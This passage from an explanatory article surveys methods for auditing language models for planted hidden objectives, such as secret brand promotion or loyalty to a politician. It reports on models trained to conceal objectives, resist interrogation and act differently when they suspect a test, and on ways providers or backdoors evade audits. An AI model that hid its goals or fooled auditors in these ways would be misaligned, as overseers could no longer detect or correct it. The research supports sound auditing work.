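All the experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and the intentions came from prompts. An objective trained into the weights may leave different traces. The closest test of this used copies of Olmo that Amram fine-tuned on the filtered answers and then ran without a hidden prompt. The method still separated the copies trained on "secretly harmful" answers from those trained on ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.94, although the first group behaved no more harmfully than the second. In this test, a high score correctly indicated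 where the training text came from but would have been misleading as a warning about the model's behaviour.

### Amplifying the difference

An auditor with log-probability access to both models can exaggerate whatever separates them until it becomes obvious. This is contrastive decoding. At every step, the software combines the two models' probabilities for the next token and draws from the result:

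ln p(amplified) = (1 + α) · ln p(audited) − α · ln p(reference) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how strongly the difference between the models is amplified. At α = 0, the text comes from the audited model alone. Suppose the next token will name a shoe brand, and the suspect brand's probability is 5% in the reference model and 7% in the audited one. Its odds are 1.43 times as high in the audited model, and each unit of α multiplies them by another 1.43. The brand's probability rises to 9.7% at α = 1 and 73% at α = 10.

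In the standard model of tuning, the audited distribution is the reference distribution times exp(r/β). Substituting this into the formula gives the reference distribution times exp((1 + α) · r/β), so the amplified model is the one the provider would have obtained with a reward 1 + α times as large.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how much this can help. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked about an unrelated marital problem, the tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α at only 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. Setting α too high produces gibberish. The amplified rate also doesn't show how often users would see such an answer, so an auditor who finds a behavior this way still has to measure how often it occurs without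 amplification.

If the tuning was heavy enough, the auditor does not need a relevant prompt. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) worked with models that other researchers had tuned on documents full of invented facts, for instance about a drug approval. They gave the amplified model either no prompt or a single word such as "The", and let it write. A language model then used 50 of these texts per model to summarize what the tuning had taught. For 16 of 20 models, the summary typically contained at least two of the planted facts with exact names or numbers.

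To exclude nonsense, this version allows only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the audited model's most probable token. This could also exclude a brand that the model promotes only mildly. For example, a brand with a probability of 7% would be excluded wherever the leading brand had more than 70%.

Swapping the two models in the formula reveals what the audited model avoids, which is harder to notice than what it promotes. *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a post on the Rosmine ML Blog, tries this on a commercial example. The blogger trained Qwen3-8B to answer programming questions with JAX, a machine-learning framework from Google, and never with its rival PyTorch. The tuned model never used PyTorch on 50 new questions. The blogger then generated answers with an ordinary Mistral model, favouring text to which the tuned Qwen model assigned low probability. These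 answers used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral's normal answers.

This is a nice illustration but weak evidence. Mistral and Qwen differ in many ways, and the post does not report the same comparison with the untuned Qwen model, so the suppression may explain only part of the increase. The post also notes that the method can't find the prompts that trigger a suppression, so someone who never asked about machine learning would have learned nothing about PyTorch.

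*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on the same ordinary web pages, without generating any text. At each position, the software records the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most in the tuned model, then counts which tokens turn up most often. This can reveal a token that has become more likely but remains too improbable for either model to write.

One test of the method used a Llama model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards and trained to conceal them. One was that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. Without being given a hypothesis, the method ranked "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic" among the top tokens, and the full list pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Spanish text revealed a belief about Spanish answers that English text had not. Such a list only provides leads,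 because an auditor can't learn from the word "chocolate" alone what the model does with chocolate.

Access is the main obstacle to these methods. Brzozowski and colleagues state that their method does not work when a service reveals only its top few probabilities, and Kocher and colleagues need scores for the whole vocabulary from two models that divide text into the same tokens. In practice, an auditor needs open weights or a cooperative provider. It may be easier to do without the untuned original model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a contrastive method, tested on 56 models with planted behaviours, that also works with a safety-prompted reference in place of the original.

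### Objectives inside a reward

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, address a similar problem from the developer's side. Their method, Obj-Disco, relies mainly on answers from versions of the model saved during training, and the reward each answer earned, rather than on comparing a tuned model with its reference. A language model reads the cases that the current list of objectives explains worst and proposes new objectives. Obj-Disco then keeps the proposal that best accounts for the reward the list does not yet explain.

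In one of their experiments, the method used only the original and final models and found a harmful objective in one of four trials, compared with three of four when it used the full series. Four trials are too few to show how much the intermediate versions help, and even the restricted method used the rewards, which an outside auditor would not have.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with a publicly available reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 20 of 34 trials, Obj-Disco reported that the model had also picked up an unintended harmful objective, such as growing more permissive about illegal or unethical acts.

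### From a consistent tilt to intent

Accidents of training can bias a model toward a particular firm as consistently as a deliberate objective can, as Parikh's running-shoe preferences suggested. An auditor who has found such a bias, described it and confirmed it on fresh questions therefore can't conclude from this alone that someone intended it.

A recurring pattern in a model's outputs can suggest a goal that nobody planted. When Brzozowski and colleagues amplified their tuned models, the outputs kept mentioning an invented expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in one model, the chair of a drug committee in another and an authority on Roman concrete in a third. A Claude model had written the training documents and reused her name, and the tuned models learned it along with the planted facts. An auditor who saw the name across five unrelated subjects, without knowing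 where it came from, might well suspect a campaign to build up her reputation.

Access to the training documents solved this puzzle, though not completely. On four of the subjects, Rodriguez appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. On the fifth, baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the amplified texts. The share of training examples that mention a beneficiary therefore doesn't reliably predict how strongly a model will favour it. A high share also doesn't prove that the mentions were planned, since more than half the documents about the drug approval mentioned her by accident.

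More comparisons of answers can at least rule out some innocent explanations. If the chatbot names Velda more often because it recommends shoes that local shops stock, it should also name other stocked brands more often, and it should not favor Velda where shops don't carry it. If the cause is a paid partnership, the extra mentions should begin around the time of the contract, appear only in the countries it covers, and stop when it ends. Such a close match to the contract's terms would be hard to explain as a side effect of training.

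To learn how often accidents produce a tilt this large, the auditor can also run the same audit on, say, 100 comparable brands that have no deal with the provider. Suppose five of them gain at least as much as Velda. If a real promotion would almost always produce such a gain, the result is about 20 times as probable with a promotion as without one. An auditor who had put the odds of a promotion at 1 to 10 should now put them at 2 to 1. Those odds justify asking the provider for documents, but not accusing it publicly. If 30 of the 100 brands had gained as much, the factor would be only about 3, and an accident would remain the more likely explanation.

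Direct evidence of intent has to come from how someone built the system. The clearest evidence would be an instruction or reward that names the beneficiary, such as the line in Grok's prompt about Musk and Trump. But since xAI blamed an employee, that line proved only that someone had acted deliberately, not that the company had decided to.

When the objective is in the weights, an auditor can look for its source in the training data instead of the prompt. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a harmful behaviour that emerged while OLMo 2 7B was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers identified the training examples responsible, and retraining without them greatly reduced the behaviour. If a provider did the same for Velda and the tilt disappeared, the auditor would know which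 examples had caused it. The auditor would still need to find out who added them, on whose instructions, and whether the beneficiary paid.

Contracts, internal messages and the provider's own test results could answer those questions. The test results matter even if the tilt began as an accident, because they could show that the provider knew whom it favoured and chose to keep it when releasing the model.

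## Goals that appear rarely and providers that evade the audit

The tests described so far work only if the auditor's prompts bring out the injected objective and the provider gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. If either condition fails, an auditor can collect any number of answers and still find nothing. This can happen in four situations:

| Situation | What the auditor sees | What would help |
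|---|---|---|
| The objective has a narrow activation condition | Normal answers to every prompt that doesn't meet the condition | Prompts that meet the condition |
| The objective affects a small random share of traffic | A mixture of answers, nearly all normal | More answers of any kind |
| The provider recognises auditors | Answers from a clean model | Looking like an ordinary user |
| Tuning has kept ordinary answers close to the reference model's | Very small differences | A more sensitive test, though it won't reveal the goal |

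A rare hidden objective is easiest to detect, in principle, when it affects a small random share of traffic, because any prompt can receive an affected answer. But the number of answers needed grows quickly as the share falls. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking whether a server really runs the model it advertises, assumes that a dishonest server mishandles at least 10% of queries. If the rate were only 0.1%, the 3/p rule implies that the auditor would need about 3,000 queries to include one affected answer, and might not recognise it. If the objective activates only under a narrow condition, even millions of ordinary prompts may not trigger it.

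### A loyalty to one politician

The best evidence on narrow activation conditions comes from Lamerton and Roger, who planted a secret loyalty to a politician in three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). They also trained the models to refuse if the user's views were not extreme or if the action would help a different politician.

The loyalty was equally strong at all three model sizes. In 200 new conversations that met the activation condition, the models encouraged the user 70%, 69.5% and 70% of the time, with 95% confidence intervals from about 63% to 76%. They did so in at most 2.5% of 200 conversations when the user's views were not extreme, and in at most 1% of 100 conversations about another politician. A judge model labelled the conversations. The researchers checked 50 labels by hand and disagreed with five, all false alarms, so the true rates are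 probably slightly lower.

Another version of the 7B model was trained without the examples in which it should refuse. It also encouraged extreme action for other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly for those who resembled the intended one. An auditor who suspected the wrong politician could still have discovered this version's loyalty, but would have had almost no chance with the other versions.

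### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five standard techniques. They asked each model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its reply for it, and wrote the beginning of its private notes. They also prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write the user's next messages as well as its own. Each technique used ten prompts, sent three times each. The researchers repeated the audit at five levels of prior knowledge and checked every apparent detection by hand:

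| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the activation condition | 17% |
| Both | 33% |

These rates come from small samples. The 17% is 5 answers out of 30, with an interval from 7% to 34%. Averaging over all five techniques gives only 3% to 6% for the three main models. By the 3/p rule, a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But every technique and model had zeros at the first three levels, so the rates there must be very low.

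A real auditor might do even worse, because models often invent a secret loyalty when asked leading questions about one. The researchers knew the true loyalty, so they could reject 35 of the 106 answers the judge had flagged as inventions. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to investigate all 106.

Knowing the activation condition probably didn't help because these prompts mostly asked about the loyalty, which appears only in a conversation with a user who has extreme views. Lamerton and Roger therefore also used Petri, an automated auditor that generates scenarios and runs conversations of many turns with the model. They ran it 20 times per model at each level of knowledge. The loyal behaviour appeared only when they gave Petri both the activation condition and the beneficiary. The condition included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. A model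 can therefore behave differently with suspected auditors even if the provider's servers handle everyone's requests the same way.

With both facts disclosed, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of its runs on the three models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs on the original version of the smallest model, which hadn't been trained to have the hidden loyalty. An auditor without a reference model could easily have concluded that a model had a hidden loyalty when it didn't.

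### Comparing the suspect with other politicians

An auditor can deal with such false leads by running the same audit with other names. For the 7B model, Lamerton and Roger repeated the five techniques with four other politicians in place of the true beneficiary, disclosing the activation condition each time. They detected a loyalty to the true beneficiary in 18% of 50 answers, and to the others in 4% to 8%.

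Comparison with the controls identifies the right person, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. There were 9 answers for the true beneficiary and 4 for the nearest control, and chance alone would produce a lead that large about 12% of the time. Against all four controls together, that probability is about 2% at most. Petri also separated the true beneficiary from the same four politicians on three of its four scoring scales, but not without the activation condition. Matched controls can therefore help confirm a specific suspicion but are much less useful for finding one.

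These auditors tried to make the models reveal or act on the loyalty. None of them used a difference test, such as the kernel test or the rank test, to check whether the distribution of ordinary answers had changed. The low detection rates therefore don't show that a difference test would have missed the tuning.

### What a small divergence gives away

The divergence on ordinary conversations was small, at 0.0019 nats per token for the smallest model and about 0.004 for the other two, but an ideal test with access to both models' distributions would probably have detected it. At the 7B model's 0.0043 nats per token, a 200-token answer provides 0.86 nats of evidence, so about four such answers would provide 3 nats.

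This is a rough estimate based on the published divergence, because the paper didn't include such a test. The researchers measured the divergence on the same kind of conversations they had used to keep the models close to the originals, so it could be larger on other ordinary prompts. Even then, the auditor would learn that someone had tuned the model but nothing about the politician.

For three further versions of the 7B model, Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples with much more ordinary data, so that the examples made up between 3% and 12.5% of the total. These versions diverged from the original about five times as much, at 0.021 to 0.024 nats per token. By the same estimate, an ideal test could usually detect the tuning from a single 200-token answer. Yet the loyalty was harder to find. Auditors who knew the beneficiary detected it in at most 3.3% of answers with any technique,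 and Petri brought it out in only 3 of 300 runs. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of conversations that met the activation condition.

### The cost of a systematic search

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could try every plausible beneficiary with every plausible activation condition. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that takes 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations. They consider this search impractical for even a moderately broad range of beneficiaries and conditions.

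The search also has to avoid false alarms across 5,000 combinations. Suppose an innocent model gives a loyal-looking answer in 5% of conversations. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would flag a combination only if at least 8 of its 20 conversations look loyal. A real loyalty that appears in half of the staged conversations would have an 87% chance of passing this threshold. If it appeared in only 40% of them, the chance would fall to 58%.

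Searching in two stages would take far fewer conversations. The auditor could hold five conversations per combination, keep the combinations with at least two results that look loyal, and test each of those with 20 new conversations. About 110 combinations that don't trigger the loyalty would pass the first stage. The whole search would take around 27,000 conversations and still find the loyalty about 80% of the time if it appeared in half of the staged conversations.

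The auditor doesn't know the innocent rate in advance and would have to measure it on the reference model, which could double the work. If that rate were 70%, as it was in Petri's runs on the smallest untrained model, neither search would work.

The bigger problem is that the search can find only combinations on the auditor's list. If the loyalty also depends on the user's profession and the auditor wants to cover ten professions, the full search grows to a million conversations and would still miss a loyalty that activates only for a profession outside those ten.

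### What cryptography proves about black-box tests

In the worst case, no feasible search of this kind can succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. A backdoor here is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering the input.

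"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor activated by a secret key, whatever training procedure the client has specified. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, even by querying both. This is a strong negative result for auditing by comparison, because the tester has a perfect reference model, identical except for the backdoor.

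The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. An exhaustive search could still find the backdoor, but it would take far too long to be practical.

The theorem covers only goals that someone with the key has to trigger, so it doesn't protect a provider who promotes shoes to ordinary customers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that inputs which trigger an undetectable backdoor must make up a vanishing share of ordinary data. If an objective changes answers for one real user in a thousand, a large enough sample of real users' questions will include some that are affected.

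*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) considers developers who scramble a model before releasing it, so that nobody can understand its workings from the weights. It shows that a backdoor can then remain undetectable even to someone who has the weights. Extending the result to language models also requires assuming a way to hide information in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, so the result is a warning about what black-box tests can guarantee, not evidence about any chatbot in use.

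Ordinary training on examples probably can't produce this kind of protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors that a trainer installs only through the labels of the training examples, which mark when the model should misbehave. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the trainer used can repeat the training and learn the activation condition too, so any condition too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

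Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was learnable, the models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing when the condition was cryptographically hard.

Lamerton and Roger also trained their loyalty from examples, so it probably has no cryptographic protection. Their auditors failed because they rarely created a conversation that triggered it. Kaneko's result doesn't solve that problem, since an outsider has neither the weights nor the examples. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining examples of the trigger remains the barrier.

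### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider who recognises an audit can evade it without a clever activation condition. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025, in which Japanese regulators searched Meta's public advertising library for scam advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

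In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for fairness audits of classifiers. In their model, the provider serves one model to users and another to the auditor, who checks whether the answers are both fair and believable. They prove that a provider who knows what the auditor would find believable can pass whenever at least one set of answers is both fair and believable, because the provider can give those answers.

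For a chatbot with published weights, the provider has the auditor's reference model and could use it to answer any prompt it recognises as part of an audit. The two output distributions would then be identical, and no test comparing them could detect the hidden objective. The auditor therefore has to conceal which prompts belong to the audit.

A dishonest provider would need to change only a few answers to evade the audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 queries, split equally between two groups, a provider could hide one percentage point of excess unfairness by changing two answers. Similarly, if a brand appeared in 7% of 1,740 audited answers instead of 5%, removing it from about 35 of them would eliminate the difference.

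The auditor can mix in check questions to which they already know the service's normal answer, for example from a public account. If the provider alters m of n answers, the chance of catching it with k check questions is:

P = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check question. If q is 0.8 and 35 of 1,740 answers are altered, the chance of detection with 50 check questions is 56%. This formula suits classifiers, which normally give the same answer every time. A chatbot's answers vary, so a single answer that differs from an earlier one does not prove that the provider altered it.

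Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the audit in a larger set of questions. For example, the provider answers 2,000 questions, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to read 400 of the answers without revealing which. By their formula, changing 220 answers would be enough to hide the same unfairness with 95% probability, compared with two when the provider knows the 400 questions. Fewer changes might also be enough, so the real increase could be smaller.

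This method requires the provider's cooperation, and the provider still knows that all 2,000 questions belong to an audit. A chatbot company could answer them all with a clean model, so the auditor would still have to compare the results with what the public service tells its users.

For a chatbot, the most direct check is to ask the same questions through a declared audit account and through ordinary accounts, then run a promotion audit on the two sets of answers. The accounts should have the same plan, location and settings. If the service named a brand less often to the declared auditor, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

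### Asking like an ordinary user

An undeclared audit works only if its prompts look ordinary. The rank test has an advantage because it doesn't repeat prompts. Zhu and colleagues point out that repeated prompts are easy to notice because many services cache prompts, storing earlier work on them to save computation.

In a promotion audit, sending each prompt only once gives the most information per answer, according to Miller's formula. But the kernel test needs several answers per prompt, and the cheapest monitoring methods repeatedly send prompts such as "x", which ordinary customers have little reason to do. An auditor therefore has to give up some disguise to use the cheapest monitoring.

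Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider might recognise which questions are likely to produce suspicious scores, even if each question looks natural. If the hidden objective activates only under a narrow condition, ordinary questions will also rarely trigger it, so making the audit's questions look more natural doesn't necessarily make the audit more likely to find the objective.

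Spreading the queries over many accounts makes it harder for a provider to notice one unusually active customer. It can also help detect an objective that affects only some accounts. But the provider may still connect the accounts through payment details or network addresses, and its terms of service may forbid the practice.

The auditor may also have to use the chatbot's website instead of the programming interface (API) that developers use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results from one don't reliably apply to the other. Its researchers sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the services. They warn that terms of service may restrict automated browsing even for research.

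At that pace, an auditor could collect 1,740 answers in a day and a half. The search of 100,000 conversations, at ten user messages each, would take more than two years. Even the two-stage version would take over seven months, during which the provider might well change the model.

Several auditors could share the work, but then they have to trust one another. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that manipulates a joint audit through an auditor who secretly works with it. If auditors repeated some of each other's queries, false reports would be easier to spot, but the audit would need more queries.

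Using conversations donated by real users almost entirely avoids the risk that the provider will recognize the auditor's queries. If the conversations took place before anyone planned an audit, the provider can't have adjusted its answers for the auditor. The auditor can give the reference model each conversation up to the user's last message and compare the model's reply with the one the user received.

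Donated conversations are rarely a representative sample. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts from users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing unsuitable ones. Those 145 didn't record how the users or the platforms had configured the chatbots, so a difference from the reference model might come from a personality the user had chosen.

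The users had also chosen which conversations to share. In an audit for hidden promotion, people who had noticed something suspicious might be more willing to donate, so the sample would exaggerate the problem. Recruiting users in advance and asking them to donate every conversation on a topic such as shopping would be better. Donors would also need a way to remove private details, though some of those details might be part of the activation condition.

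An auditor who expects a narrow objective should start with those who could benefit from it, such as the provider's owners, its major advertisers, or a government with power over it. For each one, the auditor can ask whose decisions would be most valuable to influence. A shoe company would care about people about to buy shoes, while a politician might care more about journalists, officials or undecided voters. The auditor can then write conversations that such people might have, and repeat them with rivals' names substituted as controls.

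This makes the search much smaller, but the auditor still has to guess the circumstances in which the objective appears. Recruiting real journalists or officials to ask their own questions could help. They would mention details of their work that an auditor wouldn't think to include, and one of those might activate the objective.

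## What access beyond the outputs adds

Auditors who see only a model's answers have to guess when a hidden objective will appear. Access to the model's weights or training data may reduce the guessing, because both can contain traces of the objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game at Anthropic that tested this. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about the objective tried to find it.

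### The auditing game

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models (the programs that score answers during training) rate highly, even when users would not want it. The trainers first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate behaviors. The objective did not benefit any business, but the auditors faced much the same problem as they would with one that did.

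To succeed, a team had to name the cause of the model's odd behaviour and list more than 90% of the flaws. The table shows how long each team worked before it discovered the invented documents:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
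| 4 | Prompts and answers only | More than 70 | No |

A single researcher produced Team 1's result by giving the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and checking which sparse autoencoder features became active. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about flaws in reward models. In the training data, the invented documents activated this feature most strongly.

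Team 2 first chatted with the model and noted its strange habits, such as ending an answer with an irrelevant film recommendation. The team found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject, and similar features led it to training examples that contained tags for private notes. The trainers had meant to remove these tags but had missed them in 44 of about 70,000 examples. By starting the model's replies with such a tag, the team uncovered more odd behaviour. It then listed everything it had found in one prompt, and the eighth most active feature in that prompt was about reward models.

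Team 3 could not use sparse autoencoders and in practice never looked inside the model. It wrote the beginning of the model's private notes, ending with a reminder not to mention something, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some of them mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a search for an invented person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

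Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause, although it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. One difficulty was that the trainers might have taught the model each odd habit directly. With the training data, the team could have ruled this out for many of the habits.

The training data seems to have mattered more than the weights. Team 3 succeeded with the data and ordinary sampling, and no team had the weights without the data. Marks and colleagues later searched the data without the audited model, using a small open embedding model and Team 1's sentence as the query, and the 20th result was an invented document. The features sometimes helped where text search failed. For example, the feature about reward models was active when the model put chocolate in a recipe, although the recipe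 didn't mention reward models.

The game may have been too easy for the teams with data because the documents stated the flaws outright. A provider who promotes a shoe brand doesn't have to state the reason in any training example. The rules also restricted the use of other models, so Team 4's failure is only weak evidence about audits that compare a model with a reference.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of objective. Two black-box techniques, having the model write the user's messages and having it continue text outside the chat format, had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained to resist interrogation.

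A sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model still contained a feature that activated when the tuned model exploited a flaw, for instance by adding needless decimal places. It also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, so an auditor might not have recognised its significance. The researchers didn't repeat the game with teams, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

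### AuditBench

A game with four teams can't establish which tools work best. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the same audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

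The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampled user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
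| Chat and prefilled replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools did at least as well as the white-box ones. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training. Extra evidence can distract an agent. For instance, models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

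The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Fine-tuning on examples is an obvious way for a provider to inject an objective, so the high success rates on the other models may not predict success in real cases.

Having a model write user messages can help reveal a narrow activation condition. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it had the models write user messages, they wrote as users from Anthropic, which pointed to the condition. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

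These results don't show that an ordinary outsider can do as well as someone with the weights. Having the model write the user's message, starting its reply for it, or removing the chat format requires control over the text the model receives. A chatbot's website doesn't give the auditor that control, and a commercial API may not either. None of the 13 sets of tools compared the tuned model with the original Llama, so *AuditBench* doesn't show how much a reference model would have helped.

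### Comparing activations with a reference model

White-box access does much better when the auditor also has the original model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

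δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers a model computes at position j. Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out in the average, while anything the fine-tuning adds on every text remains.

An auditor can read δⱼ by translating it into the tokens it most resembles. For a model that other researchers had tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Another way is to add a multiple of δⱼ to the tuned model's activations while it writes. With this addition, the financial model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending tripling the risk to raise returns.

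The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and had it identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models. A second agent had only the models' answers. Both agents could prompt the tuned model and the original, so the second was auditing by comparison.

| What the agent had | Found the broad objective | Found most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
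| Answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The reference can be an earlier version of the model than the one just before the fine-tuning. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the tuned chat model with the raw model from before any chat training. But a provider could remove the traces fairly easily. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, and even one part in ten weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents on average identified at most the general topic. The mixing also weakened what some models had learned, especially a small Llama model.

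Ordinary chat training left few or no traces, so the method suits a crude fine-tune on one subject and would probably miss an objective that a provider had included in a large and varied training run. Lamerton and Roger reported that diluting the training data also made the loyalty to one politician harder to detect from the model's answers. A provider could therefore weaken both this method and audits of answers by diluting the data.

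### Using a panel to explain activations

When an auditor has the weights of the audited model but no clean earlier version, a panel can serve as the reference, as it can for answers. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The auditor trains one sparse autoencoder on the activations of several reference models together. This gives a shared list of 65,536 features, the atlas.
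2. The auditor runs the panel and the audited model on the same neutral text and fits a linear formula that predicts the audited model's activations from the atlas features.
3. The auditor subtracts the prediction from the real activations and trains a second, smaller autoencoder on what is left.

The remainder is r = h − D · z, where h is the audited model's activations, z is the strength of each atlas feature and D is the fitted formula. If h were (3, 1, 2) and the panel's features predicted (3, 1, 0), the remainder would be (0, 0, 2). The subtraction mostly removes features that the audited model shares with the panel, such as those for polite phrasing, so fewer features remain that could obscure an unusual objective.

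Wu and Che planted three objectives separately in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The objectives were to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand; to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, an obsolete theory of planetary motion; and to argue for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The panel for each model was four other open models of similar size.

The researchers ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were in answers with the objective than in control answers. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs, three for each model. Its top passages in the dessert test included a recommendation to consider Lunaria Mousse. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best from a method that compares two models ranked 9th. Across the three objectives, the planted features were 5 to 22 times as active in the relevant answers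 as in the controls.

Wu and Che then suppressed the six leftover features that best separated the two sets of answers while the models wrote their answers. The share of answers expressing the planted objective fell from 100% to zero for all three objectives on both models. This is good evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour.

This was an easy test for an auditor who knew what to ask. The objective appeared in every relevant answer, so counting mentions of Lunaria Mousse would also have exposed the promotion. The ranking needed both answers that contained the objective and controls that did not, so the method has not solved the problem of finding an objective when the auditor doesn't know what activates it.

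The panel can mislead here too. In the unmodified Qwen model, the leftover features included a group about restricting rights and the media during unrest. Suppressing this group reduced the share of answers on social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. Nobody had planted these features, and Wu and Che point out that a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might have accounted for them. An objective shared by all the panel members would not appear among the leftover features.

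### Auditing the training data

Training data can reveal an activation condition that would take an outsider millions of prompts to find. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight known attacks and five harmless jobs.

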